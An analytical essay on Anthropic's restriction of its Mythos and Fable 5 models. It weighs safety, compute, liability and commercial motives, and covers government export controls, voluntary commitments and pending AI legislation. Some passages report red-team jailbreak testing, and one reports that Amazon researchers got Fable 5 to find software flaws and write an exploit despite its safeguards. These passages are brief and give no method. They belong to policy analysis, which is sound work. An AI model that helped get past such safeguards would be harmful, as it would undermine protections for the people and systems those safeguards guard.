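Anthropic officially said it was waiting because it needed better safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards a general release would require and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release".

Such a system takes more than seven days to build and test, and Anthropic had taken longer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks trying to break the safeguards. The system therefore already existed on 2 June, and outsiders were testing it.

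The 2 June post said that safeguards had to be both strong and precise, because security work and attacks look so alike. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, and blocked most biology questions and a good deal of ordinary security work. On a charitable reading, Anthropic may have decided at the last moment that it could launch without the precision. Axios quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. But the post was still a poor guide to what Anthropic was about to do, because a reader would have expected to wait months.

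The test results were fairly good. Participants in an external contest spent more than 1,000 hours looking for holes and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. An outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful one-message requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known tricks. The UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first session, but Anthropic released the model anyway. It argued that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that it could catch attackers by monitoring them.

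Anthropic also said that it doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. A company that was only waiting for chips could have skipped most or all of this expense. But a company in a hurry to sell the model might also have moved staff. Goldman (2026) notes that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock-market listing, when a popular new product would have been particularly welcome.

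### One model with two kinds of limit

The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes close to a natural experiment. They were the same model at the same prices ($10 and $50), and a token from either should have used about the same compute. Anyone could buy Fable 5 through the API from the first day, but only vetted organisations could buy Mythos 5. A lack of chips can't explain that difference, because a customer whom Anthropic turned away from Mythos 5 could use just as much compute on Fable 5.

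Anthropic has also kept vetting Mythos customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September the company opened Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows the same arrangement in November at a lower price, after a year of new data-centre deals. Security teams and life scientists can now apply through separate verification programmes, which makes the process more open, but customers still can't get access just by paying.

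Fable 5 had a second limit, on subscribers, which Anthropic attributed to capacity. Subscribers could use the model at no extra cost until 22 June. From the next day they would have to pay for it by the token, unless capacity allowed an extension. Anthropic hoped to restore Fable 5 to the plans when it had enough compute. This limit applied to any use of the model and could be removed by paying, whereas the classifiers blocked hacking requests whichever plan a subscriber had.

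Anthropic later changed the limit on subscribers. After the government's order interrupted the offer, the company extended it to 7 July, then to 12 July and then to 19 July, according to Noqta. On 18 July, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would become a standard part of its Max plans and premium team seats, where it could use up to half of the usage limits. Subscribers on the $20 plan got a single $100 credit and then had to pay by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* describes the same split for Fable 5.2.

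Competition seems to be why Anthropic kept Fable 5 in its subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the plan to remove it untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* also points to Sol, which performed similarly at a third of the cost. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had been hard to manage and said it was still investing in capacity. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to divert chips from training.

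In July, Anthropic relaxed the limit that saved compute, because a competitor had made that limit hard to keep. In the same month, it made the cybersecurity classifier stricter. If both limits had the same motive, they should have changed in the same direction.

### The export-control order

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they could establish their users' nationality.

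The order began with Amazon, a Glasswing partner that is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers and a competitor. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials, according to PBS. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

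Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It tested other models on the same material and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check it, since most of the models were on public sale.

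The company trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during routine programming. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and a significant amount of compute for testing and research.

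The legal test is clearest in the case of Fable 5, which the public couldn't use between 12 June and 1 July because of a government order that Anthropic called a misunderstanding. Anthropic's compute and its own view of the danger played no part. At the end of June Anthropic was also still coordinating with the government over which Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5 back, so it was no longer choosing the approved users entirely on its own. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had restricted Mythos first, and the government then objected when Anthropic tried to give more organisations access.

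### What waiting cost Anthropic

In October Amodei defended Anthropic's record against Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had accused the company of only wanting to win the race to superintelligence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic had a trained model of this class by February, gave it to a few partners for defensive work, and opened it to the public in June when the safeguards were ready. Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost a good part of its several-month lead because of the delay.

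Four months is the highest estimate of the delay, because it includes the weeks of testing that developers normally do before releasing a model, and would do even if they cared only about its quality. The public restriction lasted nine weeks, from 7 April to 9 June. The delay that Anthropic chose for safety was probably between nine weeks and four months, minus any time it would have had to wait for chips anyway.

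Anthropic may also have lost little revenue by withholding Mythos. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Anthropic's Opus models, so Opus cost $5 and $25, and Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus. If Zvi was right that Mythos also took about five times as much compute, a chip earned about as much per hour running Mythos as running Opus. Anthropic's chips were in full use, so they kept earning money from other models while it withheld Mythos, and each hour they spent on Opus cost the company little or nothing in lost sales.

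A lead over competitors is harder to replace. Anthropic might have used those months to win customers from OpenAI who would then have stayed. Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, and the loss of such customers is the most likely reason. The restriction also had commercial benefits. Thompson pointed out that competitors couldn't distill Mythos without being able to query it. Anthropic's own engineers could still use it. Glasswing introduced the model to some of the world's largest technology companies, several of which supply Anthropic with chips or data centres. It also helped repair Anthropic's relations with the government, which had blacklisted the company in February.

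Waiting probably cost Anthropic money overall, since it rushed to release the model as soon as it thought it could. It wrote that its priority for Fable 5 had been a safe release as soon as possible, even with safeguards that were too broad. A company profiting from scarcity would have had less reason to hurry. But nobody outside Anthropic can say whether waiting cost it $50 million or $5 billion, and a loss of $50 million would be weak evidence of its motives.

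### Results of the six tests

The restriction before 9 June and the vetting afterwards need separate columns, because compute cost explains little of the vetting once the same model was on general release.

| Test | No general release, 7 April to 9 June | Vetting for Mythos since 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Unclear: chips and safeguards arrived in the same weeks | Against compute: anyone can buy the same model with safeguards |
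| Rival | Against a forced release: no competitor had a comparable public model | Not yet a real trial: OpenAI also restricts advanced hacking |
| Legal | Anthropic's own decision at first; officials then opposed more users | Mixed: the government had a say in who got access |
| Scope | Mostly safety: partners ran critical software, though some were suppliers | Safety or liability: only dangerous abilities need vetting |
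| Cost | Weak evidence of safety: some of the lead lost, but little immediate revenue | Weak evidence of safety: lost sales unknown |
| Document | Mixed: anonymous sources cited reliability; the 2 June post misled | No internal records |

The capacity test is weakest where it's most needed, in distinguishing a wait for chips from a wait for safeguards. Anthropic rented SpaceX's data centre in May and expected to have the chips within the month, just as it was finishing Fable 5's safeguards. Because both were due at about the same time, the release date does little to show which one Anthropic was waiting for.

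Anthropic was still short of chips when it released Fable 5 to the public in June, and it responded by charging by the token and rationing subscribers. If the shortage had been its only problem in April, it would probably have released Mythos the same way, at a high price with tight caps and perhaps a waitlist. It would have had no need to inspect its customers' security. If chips had been plentiful but the safeguards missing, Anthropic would probably still have kept the public out, because it still refuses to sell Mythos without vetting, long after it became able to supply the tokens.

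This reasoning assumes that Anthropic had the same kind of compute problem in April as in June. The shortage may have been much worse before the SpaceX deal, bad enough that even a rationed release would have damaged service for existing customers. In that case the shortage alone could have ruled out a launch, and the people who spoke to the *Financial Times* would have been right about the reason for the wait as well as the shortage itself.

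Safety therefore best explains whom Anthropic admitted in April, and a shortage of compute is a good explanation for the high price and part of the nine weeks. The vetting since June can be explained more confidently, by either a concern for safety or a fear of liability. The tests can't separate those two, because a stolen hospital database would both seriously harm patients and expose the developer to an expensive lawsuit. The evidence doesn't fit the claim that the whole affair was a publicity stunt, or the statement "Compute is not a constraint" if it is applied beyond the 70 organisations under discussion. An internal schedule from March 2026 that tied the public launch to a chip delivery or a jailbreak test score would settle most of the remaining questions.

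## How far to rely on voluntary restrictions

A hospital worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether Anthropic will still be vetting its Mythos customers next year. Anthropic set that rule itself and can relax it, though the government might object. Anthropic's reasons for vetting customers are useful to the hospital mainly as evidence of when it could relax the rule.

### What would end each restriction

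| Motive | Events likely to end the restriction | Is the model then less dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Better safeguards, or tests that find less danger than the developer feared | The risk is lower |
| Safety | New owners, new leaders, or a rival with weaker safeguards | No |
| Compute cost | New chips, or a model that is cheaper to run | No |
| Liability | A court ruling, a law that shields the company, or a contract that moves the loss to someone else | No |
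| Product strategy | A rival's release, or a new business model | No, though people may already have the ability from the rival |

A limit caused by a shortage of compute is the easiest to predict, because outsiders can follow chip deals and prices. Such a limit can still be loosened in a day. A regulator counting on Claude Code's caps to slow automated hacking would have lost half of that protection on 6 May 2026, when Anthropic announced the SpaceX deal and doubled the five-hour limits.

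Fear of lawsuits can disappear just as quickly. If an appeals court held that a permission prompt was an adequate precaution, a vendor worried only about the law could drop a more expensive sandbox. Legislators could accidentally have the same effect if they protected every company that complied with a new AI law from lawsuits. Dario Amodei opposes such protection in passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that AI companies that fail to take reasonable care should stay liable even if they have complied with the regulations, and that liability alone would not make AI safe.

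Restrictions that serve a product strategy depend on the actions of competitors, who keep their plans secret. OpenAI ended DALL-E 2's waitlist five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, and people who relied on the waitlist had no promise that it would last even that long.

A developer that restricts a model for safety may later lift the restriction for a good reason, such as better safeguards, or because the people who cared about it have left. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and within a month the company had stopped enforcing its rule against misleading claims about COVID-19. Twitter's previous managers had written the rule to protect the public, and nobody outside the company could make the new owner keep it.

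### Whether motives matter if the limit works

A usage cap slows down a spammer whatever the developer's reason for imposing it. The reason still matters to anyone relying on the cap, because it helps them judge how long the cap will last.

Others would most trust limits that make a company money, because the company has no reason to drop them. OpenAI's history gives this some support. It ended GPT-3's waitlist after 17 months, but it has kept the weights of its best models private since 2020, and its business is based on keeping them private.

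Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how careful conduct can benefit a company. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that commercial incentives can also cause a race to the bottom.

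Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but doubts it proves much. A candidate who wants to work at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about it. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which encourages competitors to race too. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

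How much a voluntary limit helps can depend heavily on when the danger comes, as an invented example shows. Company A's limit blocks 90% of misuse but costs it sales, and A has a 50% chance of dropping the limit each year. Company B's limit blocks only 50% of misuse but makes money, and B has a 10% chance of dropping it each year.

| Expected share of misuse blocked | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
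|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90% | 45% | 22.5% | 52.5% |
| Company B | 50% | 45% | 40.5% | 45% |

Company A's limit does more good over the three years, but Company B's is almost twice as useful in the third year. If models are becoming more dangerous, the third year matters more.

The example makes both companies look more reliable than they are, because it assumes that the chance of dropping a limit is unrelated to the danger. In practice, a developer is most tempted to drop a limit just after a competitor has released a stronger model with weaker safeguards, which may be when the public most needs somebody to hold back. Profitable limits also tend to address threats to the company's profit, so a company might keep a distillation filter for ten years without preventing a single cyberattack.

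A profitable restriction may also stop being profitable. Meta had business reasons to publish its model weights in 2024 and to withhold them in 2026. Unless someone can explain why a restriction is profitable and what would change that, its profitability is not a reason to expect it to last.

### What became of earlier promises

The chemical industry has a much longer record of self-regulation than the AI industry does. In the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and openness. No outsider checked whether they complied, and the association had no serious penalty for members that broke the codes.

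Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's total with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a 2013 paper, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared similar plants and estimated that membership had *raised* toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

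These studies do not show that every voluntary programme fails, and neither establishes why this one did. Perhaps members felt less pressure to improve once they could point to the programme. Researchers could discover the failure only because a law required every plant to report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. It is worrying, then, that AI developers have no comparable duty to report how often people misuse their models.

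That gap limits what anyone can learn from the best study of AI companies' promises. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test their models for dangers, guard their weights and share information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

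The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The companies did very badly on protecting their weights, with an average of about 17%, and 11 of them scored nothing at all. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes work out at 17%.)

A company may score zero because it did the work without disclosing it, which would be sensible for some kinds of security, or score high only because it writes thorough documents. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign scored better because the commitments were closer to what those companies already did.

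The results for individual questions are more revealing than the totals, because they are consistent with the idea that companies keep the promises that are profitable. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since reporting a model's abilities also advertises it. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insiders who might steal or leak its weights. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their safety teams real authority or resources.

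On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made new promises to the White House by signing what President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

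The audits could improve on 2023, when nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. The size of the improvement depends on who chooses the auditors and whether the auditors may publish their findings. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their own rules

Both companies have written policies on what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing severe harm, and both have changed these policies to take account of what competitors do.

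When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

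A decent argument for this clause is that a safeguard protects fewer people once a competitor offers the same ability without it. The conditions also stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to a competitor's level. But OpenAI alone decides whether each condition is met. The clause also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards, because one reckless release is enough to start the process.

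Anthropic's change was larger. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped this unilateral commitment and promised regular risk reports instead. Its main reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, which might leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that tests for dangerous abilities were harder to interpret than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act.

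Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would do little good, but it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The main difference by 2026 was that keeping the promise might soon have become very expensive. A safety commitment gives outsiders little assurance if the company can withdraw it when keeping it is about to become expensive. In Anthropic's favour, it withdrew the commitment openly, where another company might have kept the wording but interpreted it so loosely that it had no effect.

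On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, joined scientists and technology leaders in signing a statement against the company. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the group objected to what it saw as a conflict between Anthropic's safety branding and its attempt to build AI that improves itself. The organisers cited the February change among their complaints. Anthropic still completed the largest stock-market listing on record, so investors evidently did not penalise it much.

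### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Twelve days after that statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to make its weights more secure and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

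Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It moved more than 100 technical employees from work on abilities to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones.

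The delay seems at first to be a real sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the company gave up half of it by waiting.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reached a much smaller figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in their model the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can continue smaller experiments during the delay, so the large training run should start with better methods. The forecasters expect a waiting period to have a larger effect, as long as Anthropic applies it to every new model while AI is speeding up AI research.

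| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the most dangerous level. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days.

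Lifland's estimate also matters for the cost test. If the delay hardly slows Anthropic's progress, the company gives up less of its lead, and the delay is weaker evidence that it was willing to make sacrifices for safety. The two estimates may be compatible, since a product launch, which is what affects customers, might slip by the full six weeks even if Anthropic's underlying research lost only a few days.

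The pause also freed the chips reserved for the training run, and a developer that had been rationing its subscribers could use them to serve customers or run experiments. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs and called it a pause. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake. The first reader's suspicion is speculation, but a gap would not have been surprising, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 only that month. A training schedule from before the decision would show whether Anthropic had planned a run for those six weeks.

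Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This suggests investors did not think it had given up much, but the story does not explain the rise, and other news may have caused it.

The delay is modest evidence that Anthropic was acting for safety. The staff transfer is better evidence, because those 100 people were building the company's future products and cannot do both jobs. Neither restores what Anthropic removed in February. The company has shown that it will sometimes wait, but it can still decide each time whether waiting is worthwhile.

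### From voluntary limits to outside requirements

By then the US government had begun to make some of these decisions itself. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order allowing the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary.

Voluntary restrictions proved hard to refuse. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline later that month, and two weeks afterwards OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that Sam Altman told his staff the government would approve access "customer by customer", and traces the request to two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. About 20 customers had access at first, according to O'Brien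 (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI said that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but acknowledged that it could not foresee every danger.

OpenAI therefore could not end this restriction just because a competitor had released something or new chips had arrived, which solved one of the main problems with voluntary limits. But the government had not finished designing the process, so OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no deadline to expect. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company complained that such a process keeps good tools from people who defend computer systems. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that appointees were choosing customers. "No law. No process," she said. In November, The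 Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

A restriction that depends on an official's discretion can end as suddenly as one that depends on a chief executive's. The government had wanted Mythos for its own agencies, and a future administration might approve a model as a favour or block one as a punishment. To make restrictions dependable, lawmakers would have to set out in law when officials may impose them, what evidence they need, and how a company can appeal.

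By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three large AI proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | What it would fix | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
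| June 2026 order | The government can test a model before the public gets it | Companies can in theory decline, and the rules are unpublished |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | A developer could no longer release a model that the regulator had blocked | It sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers could not be sure what they had to meet |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval before release does not by itself cover a model that staff use internally |
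| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and developers would be liable for unintended actions against third parties | Most of it would take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to improve verification, because evaluators inside a company could check whether it had kept a promise to pause. It would also help third parties, such as someone whose database was wiped by another person's agent. Its weakness is that it would take effect slowly. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of its measures would start in December 2028, and until then the public would be relying on voluntary limits and whatever the administration chose to do.

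A law has an advantage over a voluntary restriction because it also binds competitors. Suppose a six-week delay would cost a developer $3 billion if it delayed alone, because customers would leave, but $300 million if every competitor had to delay too. A chief executive willing to give up $1 billion for safety would refuse the voluntary delay but support the compulsory one. So a company that drops a unilateral promise and then lobbies for regulation isn't necessarily being hypocritical. Amodei argues for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period, and says that federal law should set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

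American law would have much less power over a laboratory in China that publishes its weights. Regulators would also have to make difficult judgments with poor tests. Lifland therefore expects disputes over blocked models to be unavoidable, but still prefers a government that can block them to companies that weigh the public's risk against their own benefit. Amodei compared independent monitors at Anthropic to bank regulators, but Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An outside evaluator who finds a broken promise and can't do anything about it is still better than no evaluator, mostly because someone else might act on the finding.

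### A procedure for regulators and customers

Before relying on a restriction, a regulator or customer can work through four questions.

1. Who can lift it? If the developer can do so alone, the likely motive is the best guide to when it will. A large customer can ask for the limit in its contract, so that the developer needs its consent or has to compensate it.
2. On what notice? The notice should be at least as long as it takes to put something else in place. A business that needs 60 days to build its own network controls, and gets 14 days' warning that its vendor is changing a default, has no protection for 46 days.
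3. Who verifies it? Customers can test some limits themselves, for example by checking every month that an agent still cannot reach a blocked site. They cannot test whether a developer has paused training, so they need someone with access to the company's records and permission to publish bad news.
4. What happens when a rival defects? The developer should say before it happens whether it would keep the limit if a competitor released a similar model without one. If it won't say, a cautious customer should assume that the limit would go.

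The answers differ a good deal among the restrictions that developers and officials adopted or proposed in 2025 and 2026.

| Restriction | Who can lift it | Notice | Who verifies it | If a rival defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards under its 2025 framework | OpenAI | A public statement, with no fixed warning period | OpenAI | OpenAI may weaken them, within limits it set |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | Review in January | Possibly the outside evaluators now working at the company | Anthropic decides |
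| GPT-5.6's limited preview | The administration, in practice | None fixed | The administration | The administration decides |
| Approval under the MONITOR Act, if it passes | The regulator | Depends on the final law | The regulator | American rivals need approval too |

If the answers are bad, the restriction can still help for a while, but the customer should also pay for its own defences. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The hospital should therefore aim to finish its most urgent repairs before the middle of 2027, even if it is confident that Anthropic will keep vetting its own customers.
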